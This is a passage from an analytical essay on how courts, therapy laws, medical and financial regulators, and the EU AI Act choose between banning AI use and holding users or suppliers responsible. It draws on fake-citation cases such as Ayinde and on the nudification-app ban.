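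*Mata v Avianca*, a 2023 New York case that the High Court summarised, shows the reason for the Irish restriction. When the judge ordered a lawyer to produce cases that nobody could find, the lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise them and filed what it wrote. Tools have improved greatly since, and a program that retrieves the actual judgment could catch many errors. But a second program's approval is weak evidence if it may have made the same mistake as the first, whereas a person who reads the judgment no longer depends on either program.

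Formal Opinion 512 is more flexible because the amount of checking it requires depends on the tool and the task. Suppose a lawyer uses AI to summarise 500 contracts. If the lawyer has checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate, the lawyer may not need to read all 500. This saves a great deal of work, but the lawyer must judge how much testing is enough, and a disciplinary panel may later disagree.

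### Who answers for someone else's mistake

Several people may handle a document before it reaches a judge, and *Ayinde* shows how a court can divide responsibility among them. A paralegal at the law centre had sent the council an email that dismissed its questions about the false cases. The judges found that she was not at fault, because Forey had written the email and the paralegal's supervisor had told her to send it. They referred the supervisor, Victor Amadigwe, to the solicitors' regulator so that it could examine how he had responded to the council's warnings and what he had done to make sure Forey was competent to do the work.

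Forey said nobody had checked her written work during the second half of her training, but her chambers disputed this. The judges asked the barristers' regulator to look into her supervision as well as her own conduct. Hussain could not blame his client, Al-Haroun, even though Al-Haroun had apologised and accepted responsibility. The judges called it "extraordinary" that a lawyer had relied on a client for legal research. Another barrister had seen Al-Haroun's material and advised against the application. The judges did not refer that barrister to the regulator, because he or she had not put the material before the court.

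Under US Rule 11, a court that penalises a lawyer must also hold the lawyer's firm responsible unless there are exceptional circumstances. This gives the firm a reason to train its staff and check their work, even when a junior signs the document.

These rules do not let a lawyer pass responsibility to a software supplier. Under HC 142, users cannot shift the blame onto an AI tool. The Civil Justice Council worried that naming the tool on a document might suggest that responsibility had moved to it. The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved the *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 31 October. A single guideline covers the supervision of "Nonlawyers, Vendors, and Automated Systems", which treats software much like an assistant whom the lawyer must supervise. A separate guideline covers agentic AI, which can take actions as well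 as write text.

Garfield Law, an English firm, uses an AI platform to write simple court documents, including the particulars that set out a claim. The solicitors' regulator allowed this on condition that the firm name regulated solicitors who remain accountable for meeting professional standards. A ban on AI drafting would have ruled out the firm's whole business, whatever the quality of its documents.

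But a supplier can prevent some kinds of error better than the signer can. A supplier that fixes a fault in its program can protect thousands of users, while each lawyer can protect only their own documents. If lawyers bear all the penalties, the supplier's main reason to fix the fault is the fear of losing customers. A lawyer may be able to sue the supplier, depending on their contract, but that does not help the court or the other side. The argument that the signer should check is therefore strongest for errors that a person can find in a public database. It is much weaker for a hidden fault, such as a document-search program that misses relevant files, because the lawyer would have to repeat the whole search to discover it.

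### AI inside ordinary tools

Forey told the High Court that she might have used AI-generated summaries at the top of her internet search results without realising what they were. The judges had no evidence that the false cases came from there, and her account was not coherent. Still, an honest lawyer could easily make that mistake. That lawyer would be breaking a ban on using AI for research, whereas a responsibility rule would only require the lawyer to check the cases.

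The Civil Justice Council worried that asking lawyers about AI would raise further questions about which uses counted, and so cause delay. It also pointed to the spread of AI through legal software. *The use of AI in preparing court documents* (2026), by the law firm HFW, similarly describes drafting and summarising tools as widely available to lawyers at every level.

Courts can still regulate use by defining it according to what it contributes to the document. The Council separated "administrative uses", such as transcription, formatting and correcting spelling, from uses that generate substantive content. HC 142 makes the same distinction for witness statements. The distinction is easier to apply to witnesses than to legal argument, because a witness needs AI for very little beyond transcription and tidying. The line was unclear for legal research software, and members of the Council's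 working group disagreed about whether to include it.

The argument also counts against some responsibility rules. In New South Wales, only people who used AI to write their submissions must verify the citations in the submissions themselves, so authors still have to work out whether they used it. Florida avoids this question by applying its rule to anyone who signs a document filed in its state courts. LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule* (2026) explains that, since 15 June 2026, signers represent that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer who copied a false citation from a textbook would be in the same position as one who copied it from a chatbot.

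### Penalties from a public rebuke to the police

*Ayinde* sets out the penalties available to an English court when lawyers break their duties to it. A judge does not have to start with the mildest and can combine several.

| Penalty | When a court may use it |
|---|---|
| Public admonition | The lawyer has broken a duty to the court, but criticism alone will rarely be enough for false citations |
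| Costs order | The court decides that one side should pay some of the other's legal costs |
| Wasted costs order, which the lawyer pays | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct caused a party unnecessary costs, and the order is just |
| Striking out the case | The false material amounts to an abuse of the court's process |
| Referral to a professional regulator | Likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer puts false citations before a court |
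| Contempt proceedings, with up to two years in prison | The lawyer knew that the material was false, or did not honestly believe it was true |
| Referral to the police | The lawyer may have deliberately used false material to interfere with justice, a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment |

The most serious penalties require proof of what the lawyer knew. Carelessness can lead to a wasted costs order or a referral but cannot amount to contempt. Judges also consider how the false material reached the court, whether the lawyer explained it promptly and truthfully, what the lawyer did to limit the damage, how much time and money other people lost, and how the error affected the case.

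The judges treated Forey and Hussain differently on this basis. They accepted that Hussain had not known the cases were false. One of the fake judgments was attributed to the judge who was reading it, and she would have known it was not hers. Hussain had admitted the error and reported himself, and the court referred him to his regulator. Forey had denied using AI. The judges saw two possibilities, both of which would be contempt: she had knowingly cited false cases, or she had used AI and lied about it in a signed statement.

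They nevertheless decided not to start contempt proceedings. Some of the facts were too difficult to settle in a short hearing, her supervisors might share the blame, a judge had already criticised her publicly, and she was very junior and working in difficult conditions. They referred her to her regulator and warned that their leniency was not a precedent.

The earlier hearing in Forey's case is good evidence for a responsibility rule. Mr Justice Ritchie said that he could not determine whether she had used AI, which a court enforcing a ban would have had to do. He could still find that she had acted improperly and unreasonably, because she had cited five non-existent cases without caring whether they were real.

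Fitting the penalty to the fault does make the result less predictable. A week after Ritchie heard the case, another judge, Andrew Holmes, dealt with different documents by Forey that also cited non-existent cases. He accepted assurances from her and her head of chambers and did not refer her to the regulator, whereas Ritchie had required a referral. The two judges may have had different information, but comparing their decisions would not much help a lawyer predict the penalty for a false citation. A fixed penalty would be more predictable, but it would treat Hussain's admission and Forey's denials alike.

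### How current rules define the duty

US Rule 11, a standard in Kaplow's sense, requires lawyers and self-represented litigants to make a reasonable inquiry before they put a claim to a court. Florida has turned part of a similar duty into a rule. Signers must state that the authorities they cite exist, and the statement is false if one does not, however hard they looked. The court may consider their efforts when choosing a penalty. Walter (2026), in *Rules Round-Up*, lists reprimand, contempt and striking the document among the possible penalties, and ABA Journal adds dismissal of the case and payment of the other side's legal fees. The Florida Supreme Court (2026) wanted one statewide duty in place of differing local orders, and it left judges' other powers to penalise people unchanged.

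Florida's wording is clear but narrow. It does not mention invented facts, and it might not cover a lawyer who cites a real case correctly for a point the case does not support. Ireland's duty is broader because it covers facts, completeness and relevance as well as citations, but users will find it harder to know when a document is "complete".

Singapore's guide for court users, which has applied since October 2024, also allows people to use AI to prepare court documents and stresses accuracy. The court may ask them to declare that they have followed the guide. Judges can therefore limit their questions to documents that look suspicious, although they may never question a well-written document that contains a subtle error.

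| Rule or proposal | What the filer answers for | Does the filer have to disclose AI use? | Does it cover self-represented litigants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Rule 11 | Legal and factual claims, after a reasonable inquiry | No | Yes |
| Singapore's guide | Accuracy of court documents | Only if the court asks | Yes |
| Florida's certification | The existence and accurate citation of legal authorities | The certification does not require it | Yes |
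| English proposal, February 2026 | The whole document, through a named lawyer | No for legal argument; declarations for trial witness statements and expert reports | No |
| Ireland's HC 142 | Content that is current, complete, accurate and relevant | Only if the court asks, apart from witness and expert declarations | Yes |

The English and Irish models both treat witness evidence more strictly, which concedes that existing duties are not enough for every document. In February the Civil Justice Council proposed that lawyers declare, in wording close to the New South Wales note's, that they had not used AI to generate or reword the evidence in a trial witness statement. It reasoned that a misleading statement could be impossible to detect, because courts do not generally require lawyers to keep notes or recordings of witness interviews. It saw less danger in statements for earlier stages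 of a case, which often summarise the background or the procedure, and proposed to rely on a named lawyer for those.

The final report moved this declaration from the lawyers to the witnesses of fact. Lawyers who sign statements about a case they are running would not have to make one, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). The working group said it was focusing on "the result of such use, not on the use itself". The declaration would not rule out any particular tool, according to Carolino's *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (2026). In practice, though, the proposal works much like a ban for the substance of a statement, because a witness who let a chatbot influence it could not honestly sign, even if every word was true.

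The Supreme Court of Ireland's *Guidance on using AI in court proceedings* is more direct. It states that people "must not use AI to generate the content of any affidavit or witness statement", and provides a declaration for them to sign. Under both countries' approaches, expert witnesses may use AI if they explain how they used it, so that the other side can test their evidence.

For everything else, the Civil Justice Council's final report relied on professional responsibility. It did not recommend making parties apply for permission to use AI, and it rejected a general duty on lawyers to name the AI tools they use, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* (2026). It recommended a practice direction that would bring together the existing duties to check documents and explain the penalties for misusing AI. In doing so, the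 Council acknowledged that lawyers need to see these duties written down in one place.

### People with no licence to lose

Referral to a regulator is central to the English system, but it cannot affect people who represent themselves. They may also not know how to check whether a case is real. In *Harber*, a 2023 tax appeal that the High Court summarised, a woman cited nine false decisions that a friend in a solicitor's office had given her. When the tribunal asked whether they came from AI, she said it was "possible" and did not see why it mattered. She had never heard of the free websites where she could have looked the decisions up.

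Courts can in theory punish users for contempt, but contempt is hard to prove. In *Olsen* (2025), litigants opposing the enforcement of a Danish judgment worth about €5.8 million relied on a summary of a case that does not exist. The judge decided "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" against contempt proceedings, because a court probably could not be sure that the litigants had known the summary was false. They could not be forced to say who had supplied it.

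Florida and Ireland give self-represented litigants the same duty as lawyers and allow judges to make them pay costs or to end their cases. A litigant with no money may still fear losing a claim, which in Shavell's terms gives them something at stake beyond their assets. But the penalty can be far out of proportion to the mistake. Someone with a good claim for unpaid wages could lose it because they trusted a chatbot's citation, while a lawyer who made the same error might pay £2,000.

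This does little to support bans, because a self-represented litigant who breaks one has no licence to lose either. The Civil Justice Council considered requiring these litigants to declare AI use, which might prompt the judge to look more closely, but noted that they might ignore the requirement. Its final report called for urgent work on guidance for them. Legal Futures reports that Colin Birss, the judge who chaired the working group, has also suggested a strict page limit for setting out their cases.

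### The other side pays first

Haringey council's solicitor wrote to the law centre on 4 February 2025 to say that five cases could not be found. The council then searched again with a barrister's help, wrote a second letter and applied for a wasted costs order. Ritchie heard the application on 3 April and ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. He also cut Forey's fees by £2,000 and the law centre's by £5,000, which left the council to pay £6,500 of the other side's costs, according to Legal Futures' *Judge condemns lawyers who produced "fake citations" to court*. The council recovered some money, but only after two months of extra work that it had not caused.

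Recovering costs takes time partly because accused lawyers deserve a fair hearing. In Judiciary UK's *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University* (2025), a solicitor facing a wasted costs application said he had not received the papers. The university's solicitors replied that they had emailed them to his usual address. The judge postponed the matter anyway to give him another chance to read them, so the university needed a lawyer at a second hearing.

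Under US Rule 11, a party who spends a day searching for invented cases cited by an opponent may have no way to recover the cost. A party who wants the court to penalise an opponent must first send the opponent the request and wait 21 days. If the opponent withdraws the false document in that time, the party cannot file the request. The waiting period encourages people to correct mistakes quickly, and a judge can still act without a request.

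Ireland's practice direction puts more of the burden on the person who made the error. Someone who finds a mistake in their own document must promptly tell the court and the other parties, explain it and supply a corrected copy with the changes marked. They pay for this unless the court orders otherwise. A party who suspects a mistake in someone else's document should raise it with that person first, and go to the court only if the response is inadequate. Haringey followed roughly those steps although no rule required it to, and the law centre replied that the false citations were "cosmetic errors". An automatic duty to correct and pay might have brought a better answer in February, but the council would still have had to do the first search to discover that the five cases did not exist.

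## How health care, finance and product law choose between the two

A court knows who filed a document and can hold that person responsible for it. But when someone describes their depression to a chatbot, nobody signs the reply, and no professional reads it before the person acts on it. If the reply is dangerous, lawmakers could assign responsibility to the user, a therapist who recommended the chatbot, the clinic that employs the therapist, or the company that supplies the program. Health care, finance and product law assign it differently, and whether a ban or a responsibility rule works better depends partly on whom the rule binds.

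### AI therapy in Illinois, Nevada and Utah

In 2025, the US states of Illinois and Nevada passed laws banning AI therapy, while Utah passed one allowing mental-health chatbots under certain conditions. The laws bind companies and professionals, and don't punish people who ask a chatbot for help.

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect in August 2025. It allows a person or company to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public only if a licensed professional conducts it, and this expressly includes therapy delivered by AI over the internet. After a hearing, the state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act does not define a violation. If an unlawful app counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $10,000, which a successful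 company could treat as a business cost. If the app has 5,000 customers and each counts as a separate violation, the maximum is $50 million.

The Act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. It exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. General-purpose chatbots are hard to classify. ChatGPT can comfort a distressed person and suggest ways to cope, which might count as improving their mental health. But OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT offers no therapy and that the self-help exemption applies.

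The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) sets more precise rules for suppliers. They may not state or imply that a system can provide professional mental health care, or let it present itself as a therapist, counsellor or doctor. They also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000. A general-purpose chatbot is not specifically programmed for therapy, so its supplier mainly has to avoid the forbidden claims. The law could therefore remove an app that psychologists designed for people with depression and leave those people with a general-purpose chatbot.

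Nevada's ban on false claims is easier to defend than its ban on specialised apps, because someone who thinks they are talking to a qualified therapist has been misled even if the advice is good. The law also accounts for the many people who will use AI while seeking mental health care, by requiring a state health agency to publish recommended practices for them.

Utah's law also applies to the supplier, but lets it keep offering mental-health chatbots. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) require these chatbots to make certain disclosures and restrict what suppliers do with users' personal information. Moen (2026) gives the details in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a comparison written for the app company Veisund. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first use, after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. The supplier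 may not sell or share users' health information, or use what they type to target advertisements. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation.

Under the Utah Code's *Mental health chatbots* section, a supplier accused of breaking the state's professional licensing laws has a defence if it can prove that it adopted and followed a suitable written policy and kept the required documents. This rewards suppliers for working on safety before anyone is hurt. The disclosures do less for safety, because users who know the chatbot is a machine may still follow its bad advice.

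| Question | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a company offer an AI therapist to the public? | Only if a licensed professional conducts the therapy | Not if the system is specifically programmed to do a professional's work | Yes, with disclosure and limits on data and advertising |
| May a therapist use AI to organise session notes? | Yes, with written notice and consent if the session is recorded or transcribed | Yes, if the therapist checks their accuracy | The chatbot law sets no specific limit |
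| May a therapist use AI to draft a treatment plan? | Yes, if the therapist reviews and approves it | The text appears to forbid it | The chatbot law sets no specific limit |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 per violation | $15,000 per violation for suppliers; professional discipline for therapists | $2,500 per violation |

### What a therapist may still do

Illinois's ban on AI therapy also makes therapists responsible for the AI uses it permits. Suppose a therapist named Ortiz buys a program that transcribes sessions, organises the notes, flags clients who sound hopeless, drafts treatment plans and sends clients encouraging messages between appointments. Ortiz may use it for notes after telling the client in writing what the program is for and getting the client's consent, and may use the draft plans after reviewing and approving them. The messages and flags are illegal, because AI may not communicate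 therapeutically with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". For permitted support tasks, Ortiz must keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use".

The ban on flags is difficult to justify. Ortiz could compare a flag with the recording in a minute, and missing signs of suicidal thoughts can be fatal. The legislature could have treated flags like draft plans, which are legal once a therapist has reviewed them. A possible reason for the ban is that a program may also miss the signs, and a tired therapist may relax when no flag appears. Reviewing the flags would not catch signs the program had missed.

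Nevada gives therapists less freedom. They may use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and organising notes, but must independently check its output for billing and session notes. They may not use it "in connection with providing" care directly to a patient, which appears to rule out Ortiz's draft treatment plans. A therapist who breaks these rules faces discipline from a licensing board, while the fines apply to suppliers and to people who falsely claim to be qualified.

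Professionals already disagree about what the Nevada law means. NASW Nevada, the state's association of social workers, tells members in its guide *AI regulation in Nevada* that they may use AI tools to assist with therapy, assessment and diagnosis. The law's text does not clearly support this, and a social worker who relies on the guide could risk their licence.

The Illinois law's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so its limits on therapists' use of AI do not seem to apply to psychiatrists. Read literally, the law would also bar psychiatrists from providing therapy, even without AI, because only a licensed professional may do so. The legislature almost certainly did not intend this. Nevada's law avoids the problem by naming psychiatrists among the providers it covers.

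Utah relies more on advice. Its Office of AI Policy offers therapists a 54-page letter on best practices, according to the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board, which compared other states' laws. The letter is easier to update than a statute, but a therapist who ignores its advice may face no penalty unless the conduct also breaks a professional duty.

### Complaints, withdrawals and lawsuits

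In August 2025 the Illinois department announced that it would have authority to investigate all suspected violations (IDFPR, 2025). Its investigations start from public complaints, according to Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*. Complaints are a reasonable way to find a company that advertises an AI therapist, but they work poorly for finding harmful advice in private conversations, because a user who trusts the chatbot has no reason to complain. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published any fines under the Act, and no court challenge seems to have become public.

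The law has still had an effect. Particle.news reports that Ash, an AI therapy app, blocked users in Illinois while it waited for clarity on how to comply. This is some evidence that a supplier with a business to protect will obey a ban before anyone fines it. It does not show that people in Illinois became safer, since those who lost Ash could turn to a general-purpose chatbot. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that the state's law may deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. The objection is stronger for apps with good clinical evidence, but Nevada's law makes no exception for them.

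States and individuals have also used older laws against chatbot companies. Pennsylvania has sued over Character.AI's "psychiatrist" characters under its medical licensing law (Ruttenberg, 2026, *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*). A private lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice*). If such cases succeed, states may not need new bans to stop chatbots from posing as doctors. Nevada's law would still spare its regulator from having to argue over whether software can practise a profession.

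Penalties on suppliers are also less useful when the supplier is bankrupt, as the company behind Character.AI is. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in its bankruptcy case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states had found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. They worried that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on children's use, and asked for protections in any sale. A fine would do little here, for the reason Shavell gave about people who cannot pay for the harm they cause, but an order that binds the buyer could still protect users.

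More states have passed laws since 2025. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported in June 2026 that Illinois and other states were increasingly regulating AI six months after President Trump warned them not to. Moen counts six states with laws on AI therapy or mental-health chatbots. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, leaves out Utah and adds Colorado and Maine. Both lists include Tennessee, but its law only forbids advertising or presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional, so calling it a ban on AI therapy overstates its scope. Tennessee's law lets individuals sue, according to Moen, but the Illinois, Nevada and Utah laws do not.

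### Doctors who answer for AI, and the hospitals that buy it

Medical regulators have mostly left the use of AI to clinicians' judgment. Ahpra, which registers health practitioners in Australia, issued guidance in 2024 that lets them use AI but leaves them responsible for the care they give. They must apply their own judgment to its output. A doctor who uses an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and writes the medical record, must check the record and get the patient's consent. The doctor remains responsible even if Australia's medical devices regulator has approved the program. In the UK, the General Medical Council applies its ordinary professional standards to AI and holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with its help.

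A responsibility rule suits an AI scribe better than an AI therapist because a doctor can check the scribe's record before it affects the patient. If the scribe records a dose of 50 milligrams when the patient said 15, the doctor can correct the number while they still remember the conversation. But a doctor who sees 30 patients a day and spends two minutes checking each record needs an extra hour. If the clinic has shortened appointments because the scribe was supposed to save time, the doctor may sign records without reading them. A rule that holds only doctors responsible does not cover the clinic, even though the clinic has made errors more likely.

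In 2026, California's SB 903 would have restricted AI in mental health care. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 903* (2026), described an overburdened health system, concern about people relying on "AI therapists" without clinical oversight, and some tragic outcomes. In the final votes, the Assembly approved the bill 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September.

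Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains Newsom's objection to SB 903, which would have let an AI program score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. He thought the bill's restrictions were too broad, including a requirement that professionals directly approve routine screening results. That requirement could slow the screening of people who show no sign of illness, but it could also let an experienced clinician catch a patient whose answers are worrying despite a low score.

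Newsom instead signed AB 1979, which puts duties on hospitals as well as clinicians. Health facilities must take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when software informs care, and AI may not independently perform work that the law reserves for licensed people. He vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding the software and limited a defence that blames a clinician for failing to override an AI system. He objected that the bill would have required the state's Labor Commissioner to decide clinical questions outside that office's expertise.

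Nonalgorithmic points out that naming the clinician as the decision-maker does not settle what happens when clinicians resist a system that their employer has bought and encourages everyone to use. A doctor who can lose their licence for accepting a bad recommendation, and their job for rejecting it, is held responsible for a decision they are not free to make. Any rule that holds employees responsible has this weakness, and the remedy is to make the rule bind the employer too.

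### Financial firms and their managers

Financial regulators already hold firms responsible for their use of generative AI. FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, told its members in June 2024 that its rules are technology-neutral and apply to generative AI, whether a firm builds the tool or buys it. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a system for supervising its staff that is reasonably designed to ensure they follow the law. If a firm's chatbot tells a customer that a risky bond cannot lose money, the firm is responsible for the misleading statement, just as if an employee had written it.

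The older rules are hard to apply to a chatbot. FINRA generally requires a qualified supervisor to approve a message before a firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A firm can review letters to individual customers in other ways, such as checking samples. A chatbot may write a different answer to each of 10,000 customers, so nobody can approve every answer in advance, but one fault in the program may affect them all. Testing the program before release is probably a better safeguard than reading a sample of its answers afterwards, though it makes sense for a firm to do both.

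In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can also hold senior managers personally responsible. Firms must assign areas of their business to named managers. If a firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the FCA can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. "Reasonable steps" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, so a manager may not learn what it requires until something goes wrong. The FCA has relied on managers' personal responsibility, and on firms' duty to seek good outcomes for retail customers, instead of writing separate rules for AI. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised this approach as too passive and asked for guidance on what managers need to know about the AI systems under their control.

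Singapore's monetary authority proposed more detailed guidelines in November 2025. Boards and senior managers would have to oversee AI risk, and firms would have to keep an inventory of their AI systems and apply stronger controls to the riskier ones. An inventory would help with finding out where people are using AI, a problem that courts also face.

The best-known penalties do not show how these duties apply to generative AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for misleading statements about their use of AI. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by Massachusetts that its lending practices, including an AI model, disadvantaged some Black, Hispanic and immigrant applicants. Authorities did not need an AI ban to act in either case, but neither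 case established how closely a firm must supervise a chatbot that writes to customers.

Finance is well suited to responsibility rules because its firms, unlike those in some industries, need permission to operate, usually have money to pay penalties, and must keep records. American brokers have to keep business communications for at least three years, so an inspector can often read exactly what a customer was told. These conditions make it likely that a firm will have to pay for the harm it causes, which is when liability works best in Shavell's model. They are missing when a person asks a general-purpose chatbot which shares to buy, because the chatbot's supplier is not that person's broker.

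### Prohibited and high-risk uses in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies first to providers, the companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based (amended text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026). It also applies to deployers, which are the businesses, public bodies and professionals that use the systems. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers.

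Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits a short list of practices, including systems that manipulate people in harmful ways and those that rate people's social behaviour and lead to unjustified treatment. The Act regulates high-risk uses separately, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job. Providers may sell systems for these uses if they manage the risks, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. Deployers must follow the providers' instructions and assign competent people to that oversight.

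EU law bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but lets them use it to rank job applications if they and the provider meet the conditions for high-risk systems. Lawmakers judged that monitoring emotions at work is too intrusive however accurate it is, while ranking applications can be useful if someone controls the errors. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice, and up to €15 million or 3% for breaching the high-risk duties.

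The responsibility rules have also taken longer to put into practice. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. The same regulation added two prohibitions that began to apply within five months. A ban does not require a standard for doing the forbidden thing safely, although the next example shows that a ban can also depend on safety standards.

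### The ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic naked or sexual image. The EU AI Act has banned these apps, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material, since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Where adults are depicted, the ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent (wording quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

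Under the EU's ban on AI nudification apps, a company may not sell a system intended to make the forbidden material. The ban also covers general-purpose image generators if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes and their providers lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the images and correct misuse that people observe or report. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. The ban applies to business and professional users only if they use the system in order to make the forbidden material.

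The rule therefore bans dedicated nudification apps outright but works more like a responsibility rule for general image generators. Banning every program that could produce a naked image would remove tools with many lawful uses. Regulators will have to decide how reliable the safeguards must be, since determined users keep looking for ways around them. The Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines, with a deadline of 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Image companies therefore had to comply before they had the final guidance.

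A teenager who uploads a classmate's photograph to such an app at home is using AI for a personal purpose, so regulators cannot fine the teenager under the Act. National criminal law may apply instead. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to create such images of someone without consent and share them publicly, where this is likely to cause serious harm. AI regulators can therefore act against the supplier, while police and prosecutors deal with the private user.

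By 5 December 2026 the ban had applied for only three days, too little time for an investigation and a fine. Enforcement will also involve several authorities. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains that the EU's AI Office supervises some systems and national authorities supervise others.

### Few suppliers or many users

If an app has a million users, one order to its supplier can stop all of them, while enforcing a ban on users would require evidence of what each person did on a private device. An inspector can also often tell from a nudification app's advertising what it is for. Courts that ban AI for witness statements can't sensibly rely on taking chatbots such as ChatGPT off the market, because the chatbots that lawyers use for those statements also have many lawful uses.

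These advantages depend on regulators being able to reach the supplier. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites known to host sexual deepfakes or similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. They concluded that most of the harm is on small sites, many of them offshore. The AI Act applies to an offshore company that supplies the EU market, but a regulator in Dublin or Ljubljana may not know who owns the site or be able to collect a fine.

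Of the 50 members in the headline figure, only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. In a separate count, 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification tool beside the person's biography or portrait. Other results were old search entries for sites that authorities had already seized, or pages that may never have held an image. The audit is therefore better evidence of how widely these sites exploit politicians' names than of how many fake images exist. It also took place before the ban, so it cannot measure the ban's effect.

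The EU's fines are weakest against the same small sites. Jarovsky explains that the maximum fine for most companies is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A large company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €140 million, while a nudification site with a turnover of €400,000 could pay at most €28,000, which it might earn back in a month. The lower maximum protects honest start-ups from ruin, but it makes little sense for a company whose whole business is illegal. Taking such a company's product off the market matters more than fining it.

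Open-weight models are harder still to control. Their developers publish the files that make the model work, so anyone can download a copy, remove its safeguards and run it on their own computer. After that, there may be no supplier a regulator can order to stop. Shultz and colleagues want EU rules to cover the misuse of these models as well as gateway sites. A rule could require the original developer to build safeguards that are difficult to remove, but it could not recall copies people already have.

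A more promising approach is to regulate the companies that small sites depend on. Shultz and colleagues recommend duties for app stores, payment providers, web hosts and the registrars that sell domain names. They also want search engines to remove every result for a site once authorities have seized it. These companies are fewer and better known than the sites' operators, and they have more to lose. One proposal would use a responsibility rule to enforce a ban, by making a company liable for failing to prevent abuse. It follows a British model in which companies can usually defend themselves by showing that they had reasonable procedures.

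But under this method, a payment company that fears liability may refuse lawful customers, such as an artist who sells nude drawings, because investigating each one costs more than the company would earn in fees. The rule should therefore require companies to act after a regulator or court has identified an illegal service, and to search more widely only if they can do so accurately.

Whether the law should also punish the user depends on who gets hurt. Fining someone who confides in an AI therapist would punish the person at risk, and Illinois, Nevada and Utah sensibly don't do it. Someone who makes a sexual image of a classmate harms another person and usually knows it, so criminal law has a role there even though police will catch only some offenders.

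Bans on suppliers therefore work best when a product has little lawful use and the supplier is known, solvent and within reach of the law. Nudification apps meet the first condition, but many of their operators don't meet the others. AI therapy companies are easier to find, as Ash's withdrawal from Illinois suggests, but the case for banning their products is weaker because some may help people who have no therapist. For those products, Utah's law is a better starting point than a complete ban if regulators also test whether the chatbots are safe. It places duties on suppliers and gives those that prepare carefully a legal defence.

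## Do people obey bans on AI use?

A ban on users is harder to check than a ban on suppliers, because people can use a chatbot secretly. Courts do not appear to have published figures on how many lawyers and witnesses obey their bans. The best evidence comes from academic peer review, in which researchers judge whether a conference or journal should publish other researchers' papers. In 2026 a leading AI conference banned some reviewers from using AI and allowed others limited use. It assigned some of the reviewers to one of these two rules at random.

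### Two policies at one conference

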